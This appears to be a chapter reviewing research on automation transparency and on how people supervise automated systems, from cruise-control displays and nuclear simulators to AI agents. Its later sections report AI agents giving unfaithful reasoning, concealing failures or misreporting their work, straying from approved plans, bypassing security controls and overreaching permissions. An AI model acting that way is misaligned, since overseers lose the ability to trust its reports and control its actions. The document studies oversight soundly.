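People might pay more attention to details they have asked for. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), using an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. In their first experiment, 73 students completed 50 missions with the simpler display, 50 with the fuller one and 50 in which they chose between the two. Before each mission, they had six seconds to look at the map and rate how difficult the mission seemed.

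In the first experiment, students chose the fuller display on 39 percent of missions, although it took no extra time, and 12 of the 73 never chose it. They chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not for those in which a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. In a second experiment with 88 other students, the figure was 43 percent, for an average of 41 percent across the two. Having the choice did not improve accuracy over either fixed display, and in the first experiment it came with a higher workload.

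The fixed displays did not differ as expected either. In the first experiment, the fuller display would have looked successful if only the hit rate had been reported, because it raised that rate from 88 to 92 percent. But it did not improve sensitivity, and students became more inclined to agree.

Tatasciore and colleagues thought that mixing missions with simpler and fuller displays might have stopped students from settling on a way to use the extra information, so in the second experiment they kept the displays in separate blocks. The overall difference in sensitivity was still not statistically significant. But among students who used these displays in the last of the three blocks, those with the fuller one had higher sensitivity. There was no such difference in the first block. This comparison involved fewer people, but it suggests that a transparent display takes practice to use.

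The researchers then combined these two experiments with four earlier ones that used similar vehicle tasks. Across all six, fuller displays raised hit rates and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, reduced workload and increased trust. They also increased people's bias towards agreeing and did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. All six experiments came from one research programme and used similar screens, so the pattern is well supported for this task but less certain elsewhere.

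In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants did the vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency led to more accurate use of the advice among people with better attention control, which is the ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore distractions, but it did not help those with less. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite experiments in which transparency did not offset the harm from time pressure or other tasks. These findings limit Norman's argument, since feedback can help only people who have the attention to take it in, and operators often have little to spare when automation fails.

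Telling people to be more careful does not seem to solve the problem. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment with the same type of task, in which some participants received a message if they trusted the aid too much or too little. The message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. It did not make them more accurate or increase the benefit of transparency.

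### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of this evidence comes from students who have practised for less than an hour. Experiments with experts are rarer, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites several and reports that they have generally supported transparency. In one of these, described in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ship's navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings.

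The most informative of these experiments tested Norman's argument in a nuclear control room. Skraaning and Jamieson, who had argued against levels of automation, wanted to know whether better displays could make up for automation that worked out of sight. Their paper, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), reports three experiments with licensed operators.

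The first two experiments dealt with automatic controllers and programs that act on individual parts of the plant. The operators ran the plant and responded when something went wrong. In the transparent version, the screens showed automatic activity next to the equipment it affected. Operators also had detailed displays of the controllers, and visual and spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

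Van de Merwe and colleagues report that the transparent version helped operators respond faster, detect more deviations in the plant and achieve more of their goals. Operators also found the work less complex. Unlike the vehicle experiments, these experiments measured how people acted when the plant required intervention, not only whether they accepted advice.

Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when spoken messages included the reason equipment had failed as well as what had failed. Messages that only identified the failed equipment brought no improvement. This fits the view that reasons help people understand a situation. However, the only evidence of improvement is the operators' ratings of their own awareness.

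The third experiment had a different result. A single automatic agent now ran the whole plant through a start-up from cold, while the operators monitored it and stepped in if the sequence was interrupted. In the less transparent version, they had to infer what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. In the transparent version, two extra displays showed which part of the sequence was running, any alerts, and the agent's past, current and planned actions.

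The extra displays about the automation did not improve operators' awareness, workload or achievement of goals. Operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its readings less, so the displays seem to have left them knowing less about what the automation was controlling.

Several things had changed at once: the automation was an agent in charge of the whole plant, the operators mostly watched, and the new information was on separate screens instead of beside the equipment. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not follow the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from individual components to agents. Researchers could test whether the agent or the separate screens caused the problem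 by running the same start-up with the agent's activity shown on the plant displays that operators already watch.

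## Showing the limits of the automation

A display can show what the automation is doing and why without showing how close it is to a situation it cannot handle. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a set speed on an open road and slows the car to keep a fixed gap behind a slower vehicle. But it can use only part of the car's braking power, and its radar can lose the vehicle ahead in heavy rain. Either limit can let the gap shrink, and the driver then has to notice and brake.

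Drivers often misjudge these limits. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) cites an experiment by Nilsson (1995) in which drivers approached a stationary queue without intervening because they believed the system would cope. In another, by Stanton and colleagues (1997), the system accelerated unexpectedly during routine driving, which led to a collision a third of the time.

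### Ecological interface design

One remedy is to warn drivers when a crash is imminent. Seppelt and Lee tried to keep them informed all along, using ecological interface design, an approach that Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990 for complex systems such as process control plants. The designer first describes the work at several levels, from its purpose down to the physical parts. Each level explains how people and equipment achieve the one above it. For following another car, the levels might look like this:

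| Level | Following another car |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Make progress without hitting the car ahead |
| Physical laws and priorities | The room needed to slow down depends on both cars' speeds and how hard each can brake |
| Functions | Measuring the gap, choosing a speed, braking |
| Equipment | Radar, engine and brakes, and what each can do |
| Physical form | The positions of the cars, the wet road, the place of the radar on the car |

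The analysis identifies the constraints that physics, safety and the equipment place on what the operator can do. The designer then draws the current state and the constraints in one picture, so that the operator can see how close the state is to them. In a car, showing only the distance to the vehicle ahead would be a poor choice, because a gap of 40 metres is generous at 30 km/h and short at 110 km/h. The constraints also apply in situations that the designer did not foresee, so the picture should still be useful when no procedure fits.

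People should be able to understand a display of the automation's limits at a glance. Carsten and Martens (2018) explain in *How can humans understand their automated cars?* that the aim is to let people act from practised skill or familiar rules, because working a problem out from first principles is slower and less effective.

### A display for adaptive cruise control

Seppelt and Lee modelled their simulated cruise control on a 2004 Mercedes-Benz. It stayed 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead and braked at up to 0.28 g, about a third of the car's braking power. If the car ahead brakes at 0.75 g for one second, it slows by about 26 km/h. The cruise control needs about 2.7 seconds to slow its own car by the same amount, so the gap narrows.

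The display was a single yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. Three quantities controlled it:

| Quantity | Calculation | What the driver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Distance ÷ own speed | The shape moves down as the headway gets shorter |
| Time to collision | Distance ÷ (own speed − speed of the car ahead) | The shape grows taller as a collision gets nearer |
| Closing speed | Own speed − speed of the car ahead | The shape grows wider as the car closes in faster |

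Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 37.5 metres behind another car at the same speed. The headway is 1.5 seconds and the closing speed is zero. If the car ahead suddenly slows to 20 metres per second, the headway is still about 1.5 seconds at first, but the time to collision is now 7.5 seconds. The shape has hardly moved down, but it has become taller and wider, so the driver can see the danger before the gap has shrunk much.

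The shape was a triangle pointing down, like a yield sign, when the driver was closing in on the car ahead or matching its speed. It became a trapezoid when the car ahead pulled away. Fixed dashed lines marked the 1.5-second headway and the limit of the cruise control's braking. If the shape grew past the second set of lines, the driver had to brake.

To show the radar's limits, the display faded the yellow to grey as the rain got heavier. When the radar lost the car ahead, the shape froze until the radar recovered, then jumped to the correct position.

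### How drivers used it

Seppelt and Lee tested the display in a simulator with 24 drivers, and half of the drivers had it. Each driver made two 20-minute trips by hand and two with cruise control available, in rain and in heavy traffic. The cruise control could fail up to 44 times on each trip where it was available, either because the car ahead braked too hard or because the radar stopped detecting that car. Drivers chose when to use the system and also answered spoken questions about restaurants.

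In traffic, drivers without the display had five collisions and those with it had none. Drivers with the display braked at a headway of about 1.5 seconds no matter how severe the failure was, while the others reacted more slowly to the more severe failures. Drivers with the display also made eight of the ten interventions in traffic that the researchers classed as proactive. But the groups did not differ significantly in the overall proportion of interventions that were safe.

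The display made no clear difference to how drivers responded to radar failures in the rain. Drivers in both groups used cruise control little in those conditions, so they experienced few failures.

The collision result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated the five collisions as independent when one driver may have had several. The braking results are stronger evidence. Drivers seem to have learned to use the display by watching it, since the instructions did not explain the three quantities or what the dashed lines meant.

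Failures were far more common in the study than on a real road. Seppelt and Lee thought this might understate the display's benefit, because drivers rely more on a system that seldom fails. It could also overstate the benefit, since drivers may stop looking at a display that seldom shows anything important.

This experiment compared the display with no display, so it could not show whether continuous information works better than warnings. The same researchers later made that comparison in *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019), which reports two simulator experiments with 48 drivers. Drivers given continuous information relied on cruise control more appropriately, stepped in early more often and understood the system better than drivers given separate warnings. The second experiment compared visual, sound and combined displays, and the combined display worked best.

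### Announcing each limit

A simpler design is to alert the driver when the car reaches a limit. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this with 45 drivers, who each made five 25-minute trips through a simulated city. The car steered and controlled its speed while the driver supervised. For 22 drivers, the system handled every situation until the last trip. For the other 23, it reached five limits on each trip, such as certain left turns or heavy rain. Four seconds before the system switched off, a message and a sound told them to take over.

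Near the end of the last trip, the system failed without warning in both groups. It drove past a 10 km/h sign towards a construction barrier while the instrument panel still showed it as active. Among drivers who had encountered no limits, 19 of 22 had not intervened before the sign, and eight of these came within 1.5 seconds of a collision or crashed. In the group with announced limits, 15 of 23 had not intervened before the sign, and four came that close or crashed. This group reacted significantly faster. Two drivers crashed in the first group and one in the second.

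Nkusi and colleagues concluded that announced limits keep trust realistic and improve reactions. However, they ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart, and the second group already trusted the system less before its first trip. Those drivers had also practised taking over on every trip. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the announcements from the effects of practice and of differences between the groups.

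### Confidence and uncertainty

Some limits have no sharp boundary. Heavy rain makes a radar failure more likely but does not determine when it will happen, so a display can only show how uncertain the system is. Some displays give a confidence figure, the system's estimate of the probability that it is right. This figure is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. When the system reports 90 percent confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten.

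In Seppelt and Lee's first display, fading colour showed uncertainty. They tested this on the rain trips and concluded that it was a poor cue because it made the frozen shape, the sign that the radar had actually failed, harder to notice. They suggested showing uncertainty with a coarser image instead.

Giving people figures for an aid's confidence has not clearly worked better. In one of the Western Australian vehicle experiments, telling students how confident the aid was made no overall difference. Telling people the reason for the uncertainty may help more. Seppelt and Lee cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in which people relied on an aid more appropriately when they knew why it might make mistakes.

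### Forces on the steering wheel

With haptic shared control, drivers can also feel the automation starting a turn without looking at a screen. A motor turns the steering wheel towards the automation's target angle while the driver keeps hold of the wheel. In a simple version, the turning force is k × (target angle − actual angle), where k sets how strongly the motor pulls. When k is low, the driver feels a nudge and can easily steer elsewhere, but overriding the automation takes more force as k increases.

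Researchers have found that this kind of guidance can improve driving and reduce the driver's workload.

The force on a steering wheel shows the driver which way the automation is steering, but not why or how close the automation is to a limit. If the automation has missed an obstacle, the wheel may pull towards the obstacle as firmly as it would along a clear road, so that the driver and the automation work against each other. Vreugdenhil's *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* adds a visual display to the steering forces.

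Engineers can also reduce conflicts by building a model of the driver's steering into the controller, according to *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*. The review found that researchers had mostly tested such systems in simulators and seldom in real vehicles.

### Six principles for automated cars

Carsten and Martens propose six principles for designing the interface of an automated car, which for them includes the way the car moves:

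- Drivers should understand what the car can do and what it is doing now, including whether it is controlling the speed, the steering or both.
- Their trust should match what the system can actually do.
- They should pay as much attention as the system requires. In 2018, a BMW asked drivers to put their hands back on the wheel after about 4 seconds, while a Tesla waited about 3 minutes.
- The car should not surprise them. If it cannot handle what lies ahead, it should explain why and count down to the handover.
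- They should feel comfortable, which requires smooth and predictable driving as well as reassuring information.
- The controls should be easy to use and similar from one car to the next. In 2016, US regulators required Fiat-Chrysler to recall over a million vehicles whose unusual gear selector had led drivers to think they were in Park when they were not.

Several cars on sale at the time did not show the limits of their automation clearly. In a Volvo and a Mercedes, a steering wheel symbol changed from green to grey when the system could no longer steer properly. If the change was silent, a driver who was correctly watching the road might not notice until the car began to drift. Tesla's screen showed the lane lines and surrounding vehicles that the car had detected. Carsten and Martens thought this was better for building trust than for preparing drivers to intervene, because drivers had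 to look away from the road to work out what the car had not detected.

The principles can conflict. A reassuring picture makes a passenger comfortable, but may make a supervisor less watchful. A more reliable system surprises drivers less often, but they are less ready when it does. Carsten and Martens based the principles on earlier research and a review of existing cars, and did not test them as a set.

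One of their recommendations is to use the car's map to prevent drivers from switching on the automation where it does not work, which reduces the need for a display. This is effective for limits that depend on the type of road, but less so for limits that change from moment to moment. For example, a car may take a bend safely behind a slower vehicle but take it too fast when the road is clear.

### When the display is wrong or distracting

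A display that uses the same sensors as the automation can fail with it. When rain caused the radar in Seppelt and Lee's simulation to lose the car ahead, the cruise control accelerated towards 55 miles an hour as if the road were empty, while the shape on the display froze and still showed the earlier gap. A second sensor could expose the error, but only if the rain did not affect it too.

The system may also fail to detect that it has reached a limit, as when the car in the city simulation drove at the barrier. For this reason, Carsten and Martens doubted the value of a proposed "health bar" showing how reliable a car's automation is at each moment. Cars often indicated that they had detected the lane markings and still drove out of the lane. Even when the reading is correct, the system may fail a fraction of a second later.

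Finally, drivers have to divide their attention between the display and the road. Seppelt and Lee's first display did not seem to overload them. In the rain, drivers with the display answered the restaurant questions in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for drivers without it, and were no less accurate. But the questions were spoken, so drivers did not have to look away from the display to answer them.

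Visual tasks may be a particular problem when drivers have to take over from automation. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which automation failed without warning. When drivers had been doing a visual task on a screen near the gear lever, they left their lane more often and took longer to regain control than when they had only been watching the road. Their eye movements were also more erratic, apparently because they were searching both the road and the dashboard for information.

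In the city simulation, drivers who had encountered announced limits looked at the instrument panel more than the other drivers. Nkusi and colleagues counted this as better monitoring. But the panel did not indicate the final failure, so drivers could discover it only by watching the road.

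## Explaining machine-learned controllers and AI agents

Degani and Heymann could check an autopilot against its pilot's beliefs because engineers had programmed its rules and could list its states. Nobody can list the states of a controller that learned its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output resembles the examples, and the finished network may behave in ways that no engineer chose. A car controlled by such a network might always stop beside parked vehicles but have no "parked vehicles" mode that a display could show or an instructor could teach.

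Supervisors therefore depend on explanations that someone has to construct. Many methods are post hoc, meaning they analyse a trained network and offer a plausible reason for its output, although the network may have reached that output in another way. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what caused the decision. An unfaithful explanation can leave a supervisor more confident in a wrong mental model.

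### A planner that decides through named concepts

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, rebuilt part of a self-driving car's planner to make its explanations faithful. The planner chooses the car's trajectory, the path and speed it will follow next, using a description of the scene from the car's perception system. The researchers, from MIT, Harvard and the self-driving car company Motional, began with a neural network that had learned from 80 hours of expert driving. It chooses a trajectory in four steps:

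1. It summarises the scene as a list of numbers, h.
2. It generates 146 candidate trajectories, each written τ.
3. For each candidate, an encoder E combines τ with h to produce another list of numbers, E(h, τ).
4. A reward layer R converts that list into a single score, which is higher the more the trajectory resembles human driving.

The car follows the candidate with the highest score:

τ̂ = arg max R(E(h, τ))

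Here "arg max" means the trajectory with the highest score. An engineer can read every number in E(h, τ), but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, so reading them doesn't explain why that trajectory was chosen.

Kenny and colleagues replaced the reward layer with two new layers. The first, a classifier C, converts the unnamed numbers into values for eight or ten named concepts, depending on the version, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second, a new reward layer R′, scores the trajectory from those values alone:

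τ̂ = arg max R′(C(E(h, τ)))

The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged and trained the new layers to match labels describing each scene while choosing the same trajectories as the original planner. In simulation, the driving scores of the two versions differed by less than 1 percent.

The researchers call these explanations causally faithful because the final scoring uses only the concept values. If the planner selects stopping, those values made stopping score highest. In a post hoc design, by contrast, removing the classifier would not change how the car drives.

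This guarantee covers only the last step. It can show that the planner treated a scene as containing a stopped vehicle, but not why the earlier layers produced that value. The names are also only as accurate as the classifier. On data held back from training, its mean accuracy was 54 percent. On average, it detected 77 percent of the real cases of a concept (its recall), and 23 percent of its detections were real (its precision). If a concept with exactly these figures applied to 100 scenes, the classifier would detect it in 77 of them, and also in about 258 scenes where it did not apply. Performance varied widely between concepts, and the classifier recognised slow driving well but almost never recognised a nearby cyclist.

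### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues put the system in a real car on a private track. A safety driver watched the car and could take over, while a screen showed the concept values as percentages. The researchers set only a general plan for each day and studied whatever surprises came up.

The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen indicated "close to another vehicle", which meant within 3 metres. The driver moved the car further away from some parked cars and switched the automation back on. The value fell, and the car drove on.

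At another place, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But shortly before each stop, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although no vehicle was ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same spot with a similar pattern of values.

In the third surprise, the car reliably stopped in time for a cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent. After noticing this, the driver began switching the automation on at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner had never received information about cyclists and had been choosing trajectories that would have hit this one. A separate safety system had been stopping the car. A driver who judged the planner by the car's behaviour would have concluded that the planner could handle cyclists.

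The cyclist case is the most useful of the three because the explanation exposed a fault that good results had hidden, and the driver acted on it. The parked-car case is weaker evidence for the new design because the team tested a simpler version, in which the classifier worked alongside the original reward layer and had no influence on the car. Its explanation was correct, but post hoc. So the track tests show that naming concepts can help a driver, but not that a faithful explanation helps more than an unfaithful one.

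### How an inaccurate display can help

A display that misdescribes the road three times out of four can still be useful. Drivers can already see the road, so they need the display to show how the planner has classified it. The reading of a stopped vehicle beside the cone was wrong about the road, but it correctly explained why the car braked. Kenny and colleagues argue that concepts with low accuracy are often particularly useful, because they reveal situations that the planner has not learned to tell apart.

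This works only if drivers know that the screen shows the planner's version of the scene. Someone who took it as a description of the road might search for a vehicle that did not exist. False readings also help only when they accompany a change in the car's behaviour. On the track, the car tended to slow down when the value for a stopped vehicle rose above 50 percent, so that reading gave useful warning. For "close to another vehicle", the researchers used a threshold of 94 percent, which a driver could hardly have guessed. If a concept often registered while the car drove normally, drivers would probably learn to ignore it, as operators do with alarms that are usually false.

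### What people learned from replays

To test the explanations on more people, Kenny and colleagues showed video replays of the three track events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Participants chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and rated their confidence. They then watched the same video with the concept values added and answered again.

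Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved on the question about reasons. Improvement included becoming more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. People whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions, which supports a link between the two, but the study had no group that watched the video twice without explanations. The added label also pointed towards one of the two answers, so some participants may have chosen that answer without understanding much more about the planner.

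A further study with 100 people did have a control group. The team drove the car around Las Vegas with the new planner running in the background, then chose clips that resembled the track events. They excluded one participant, leaving 51 who saw concept values and 48 who saw only speed and steering. Each clip ended in a blank screen and questions based on SAGAT, the pause-and-question method for measuring situation awareness. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the surprising clips.

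| Type of question | Surprising clips | Unsurprising clips |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: what information does the car have? | 1.29 better (0.86 to 1.72) | 0.09 better |
| Comprehension: why is it doing that? | 1.00 better (0.58 to 1.41) | 0.51 worse |
| Projection: what would it do if something changed? | 0.61 better (0.20 to 1.01) | 0.14 worse |

The benefit was smallest for prediction, which matters most to someone who may have to take over. None of the differences for unsurprising clips was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the explanations did no harm there. But half a standard deviation is a sizeable drop in comprehension, and groups of about 50 are too small to rule out real harm.

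For safety reasons, a person drove the car throughout the clips, so participants were explaining and predicting human driving, which the researchers had selected to resemble what the planner did in the track events. Only six clips were surprising, and participants did not have to brake or steer. The results are good evidence that concept labels can correct people's first guesses about a few kinds of surprise. They don't show how often the labels would mislead a driver over months of ordinary use, or whether the labels would lead drivers to take over sooner.

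### Explaining advice that may be wrong

The driver on the track could test an explanation by moving the car or removing the cone, but people who receive advice from an AI system often can't run such a test. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied what explanations do in that case by asking 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. A language model assessed each car from its photographs, then from its specifications, and then from both together. The combined assessment was its overall advice, which was right for 75 percent of the cars.

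Each participant judged 16 cars in one of four conditions. Some saw only the overall advice. Others also saw the separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| With separate assessments | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
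| With an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| With separate assessments, each explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance", and it rose by 5.1 percentage points from the first condition to the last. Most of the increase came from participants following the advice 9.2 points more often, which would have added 4.6 points even if they had chosen at random which extra advice to follow. Participants in the last condition caught fewer of the system's mistakes than people who had seen no explanation. Everyone would have been right more often, 75 percent of the time, by accepting all the advice.

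Seeing the separate assessments made people more likely to follow the overall advice when the two matched, but had no effect when they conflicted. When the assessments matched, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 71 to 80 percent but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25 percent. Participants seem to have treated the match as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right equally often whether or not the assessments matched. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share its errors.

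The benefit of written explanations was statistically significant in the test the researchers had specified in advance (p = 0.025), but the benefit of separate assessments narrowly missed significance (p = 0.074). Participants in this study got no feedback, and the explanations described how the system had reached its advice without adding new facts about the car. In other systems, a conflict between sources may be a real sign of error, and people who received feedback might learn to use it.

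### Supervising an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, editing files or running commands. Its user supervises it much as a pilot supervises an autopilot, but an agent can take a far wider range of actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures before releasing them. Somebody therefore has to judge the actions as they happen.

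When an AI agent carries out a task, the user usually steps in at three points. If the task is to buy museum tickets, the user can first approve the agent's plan or edit it, for instance to make the agent use the museum's own website. During the task, the agent asks permission for certain actions, such as paying. Afterwards, the user reviews the result and decides whether to accept it.

The user of an AI agent relies on a trace, a record of the agent's plan, actions, stated reasons and often screenshots. Because the agent writes much of this record itself, the trace may not be faithful to what the agent did or why. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's written reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, and other research in which agents concealed failures in their reports. Traces can also be wrong about simple facts. In one test, a user asked an agent to add garlic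 puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the basket. The user believed this, but the basket held only two.

### Finding mistakes in a trace

That test comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for an agent that browses the web.

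In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

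The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Participants recognized 39 percent of wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52 percent with the summary and 65 percent with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard those tasks were.

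Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because the agent can carry out a step badly even when the sequence of steps is sensible. But participants felt lost when they couldn't see the process, and they went back to the full trace most often when using the specification.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked a specification to the full trace. Users could click a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages the researchers report.

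| | Ordinary trace | Linked specification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, entirely because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. They caught no more mistakes than before, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. The samples are too small to estimate any of these effects precisely. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

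The green ticks beside the requirements are one likely cause of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the specification by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly showed that the agent had met it. A car display that relies on the automation's own radar has the same weakness. Participants could also use a browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

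### Code that looks right

When software developers use agents to write code, they can run the result, which should make checking easier. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment identifying the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect but passed those checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

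Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 cases, or 79 percent. Carelessness explains little of this, because nearly everyone did some checking of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
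| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects without a targeted test.

The most common failure was to check the program without checking anything relevant to the defect. In one task, for example, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to check its work would reveal this. A user had to spot the mistake in the code or test a charge with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Participants also missed defects that their tests had exposed. In five tasks, they produced output that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

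Programming skill helped more than experience with AI agents, which made no clear difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and beginners 17 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who fixed a defect spent almost twice as long on the task as those who did not (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and typed for a smaller share of that time, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate the two groups. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks, tests or messages could easily rate the less effective people higher.

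These were short laboratory exercises with planted defects. The defects varied widely in difficulty, and participants fixed one 8 percent of the time and another 75 percent. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to be worth much effort. Professional developers may check code more carefully when they have to maintain it, but they also have much more of it to check.

### Approval fatigue

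Another problem with checking during the task is that agents ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Developers could therefore be wrong to interpret a long record of approvals as growing trust, since it may reflect habit or a deadline.

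Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem reinforces itself. Approving a stream of routine actions wears down the attention and critical judgement that approval requires. If developers then use approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, they may reward confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept. This second step is a prediction, and the paper gives no example of it happening. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, so its user must follow a plan as the agent carries it out.

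Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the largest set of figures, which the company used to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, but most of the actions were probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

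Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would not damage anything of their own. The fall over the session may also be partly due to a change in who was still answering prompts, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. People were more alert in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants who had to approve actions individually refused 60 percent of those that went too far. The two experiments used different tasks and actions, so neither rate is a general estimate of human vigilance, but both are far too low for a safeguard meant to stop serious harm.

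In the initial sample of the same experiment, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual prompts did, although only 16 people in that sample wrote rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and commercial products, concludes that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over.

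An automatic reviewer changes the function allocation so that the machine judges most actions and the person hears only about the difficult ones. If Anthropic's figures hold up in ordinary use, this is safer than asking a tired person to judge the actions. But it doesn't improve the person's understanding and may reduce it, because a user who sees fewer of the agent's actions has fewer chances to notice that it has misunderstood the task.

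### Checking the work against the user's mandate

Prompts also have a weakness that closer attention would not fix. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, sending a file to a colleague is harmless unless the agent copied confidential figures into it ten steps earlier. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that an agent can respect every permission and still go beyond what its user wanted.

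People seem to be better at judging an agent's plans than its permission requests. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. A plan is closer to users' own aims, which they know well, and they review it once instead of answering dozens of requests. But approving a plan is not enough, since the agent may not follow it.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and identified 6,623 descriptions of an agent departing from its user's expectations, which they sorted into 23 categories. In about 12 percent of these descriptions, the agent strayed from the expected course, often from a plan the user had approved, and in 10 percent it misreported what it had done. These shares reflect what people choose to post about, so they do not show how common each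 failure is.

The researchers then gave descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users. Participants generally thought the most serious failures, such as bypassing a security control or taking a drastic step without asking, were also the hardest to notice (correlation −0.61). These ratings were opinions, and the researchers did not test whether participants would have caught the failures.

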